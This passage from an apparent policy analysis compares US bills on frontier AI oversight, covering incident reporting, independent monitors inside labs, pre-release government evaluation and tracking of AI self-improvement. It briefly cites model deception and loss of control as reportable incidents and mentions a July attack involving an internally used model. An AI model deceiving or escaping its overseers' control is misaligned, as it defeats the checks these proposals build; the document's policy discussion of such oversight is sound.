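| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Introduced in July, since revised | In the July version: a safety framework, reports on new models, registration, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced December 3 | Enough evidence to win approval before a release, with checks by independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | The models themselves, for government evaluators inside the company to test before internal or external use |

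The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have closed California's gap. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, loss of control would have counted as a critical safety incident even if no one was injured. The earlier discussion draft had also dropped the injury requirement, but it omitted deception by a model, which the July version restored. Reports would have gone to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that developers would have had to disclose their ownership and appear in a public registry. The Foundation for American Innovation liked that the bill relied on licensed outside verifiers instead of detailed standards written into law.

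Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the July bill, no longer formally backs Trahan's revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards, but a reporting duty doesn't need them, because a count of incidents is useful to Congress even if the law doesn't define an acceptable number.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies and said legislation was needed to bind every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act would produce the most information just before a release, when a lab most wants something from the government. But like the current government reviews, it would reveal little about models that a lab uses only internally, such as the one most involved in the July attack.

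The SAFE AI Act would come closest to solving that problem, because government evaluators would see a model before the lab's own staff could use it. Beyond collecting information, CAISI could require a lab to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues reasonably call a very long wait.

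Under narrower bills, the government would collect less information. A June bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The value of that tracking would depend on whether labs had to supply the data, since their internal records are the only good source.

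All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help the people sending informal requests sooner than any bill would. Casar and the other House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August will be in the majority, and committee chairs from their party will have subpoena power. Their letters already contain the questions that the two companies didn't answer.
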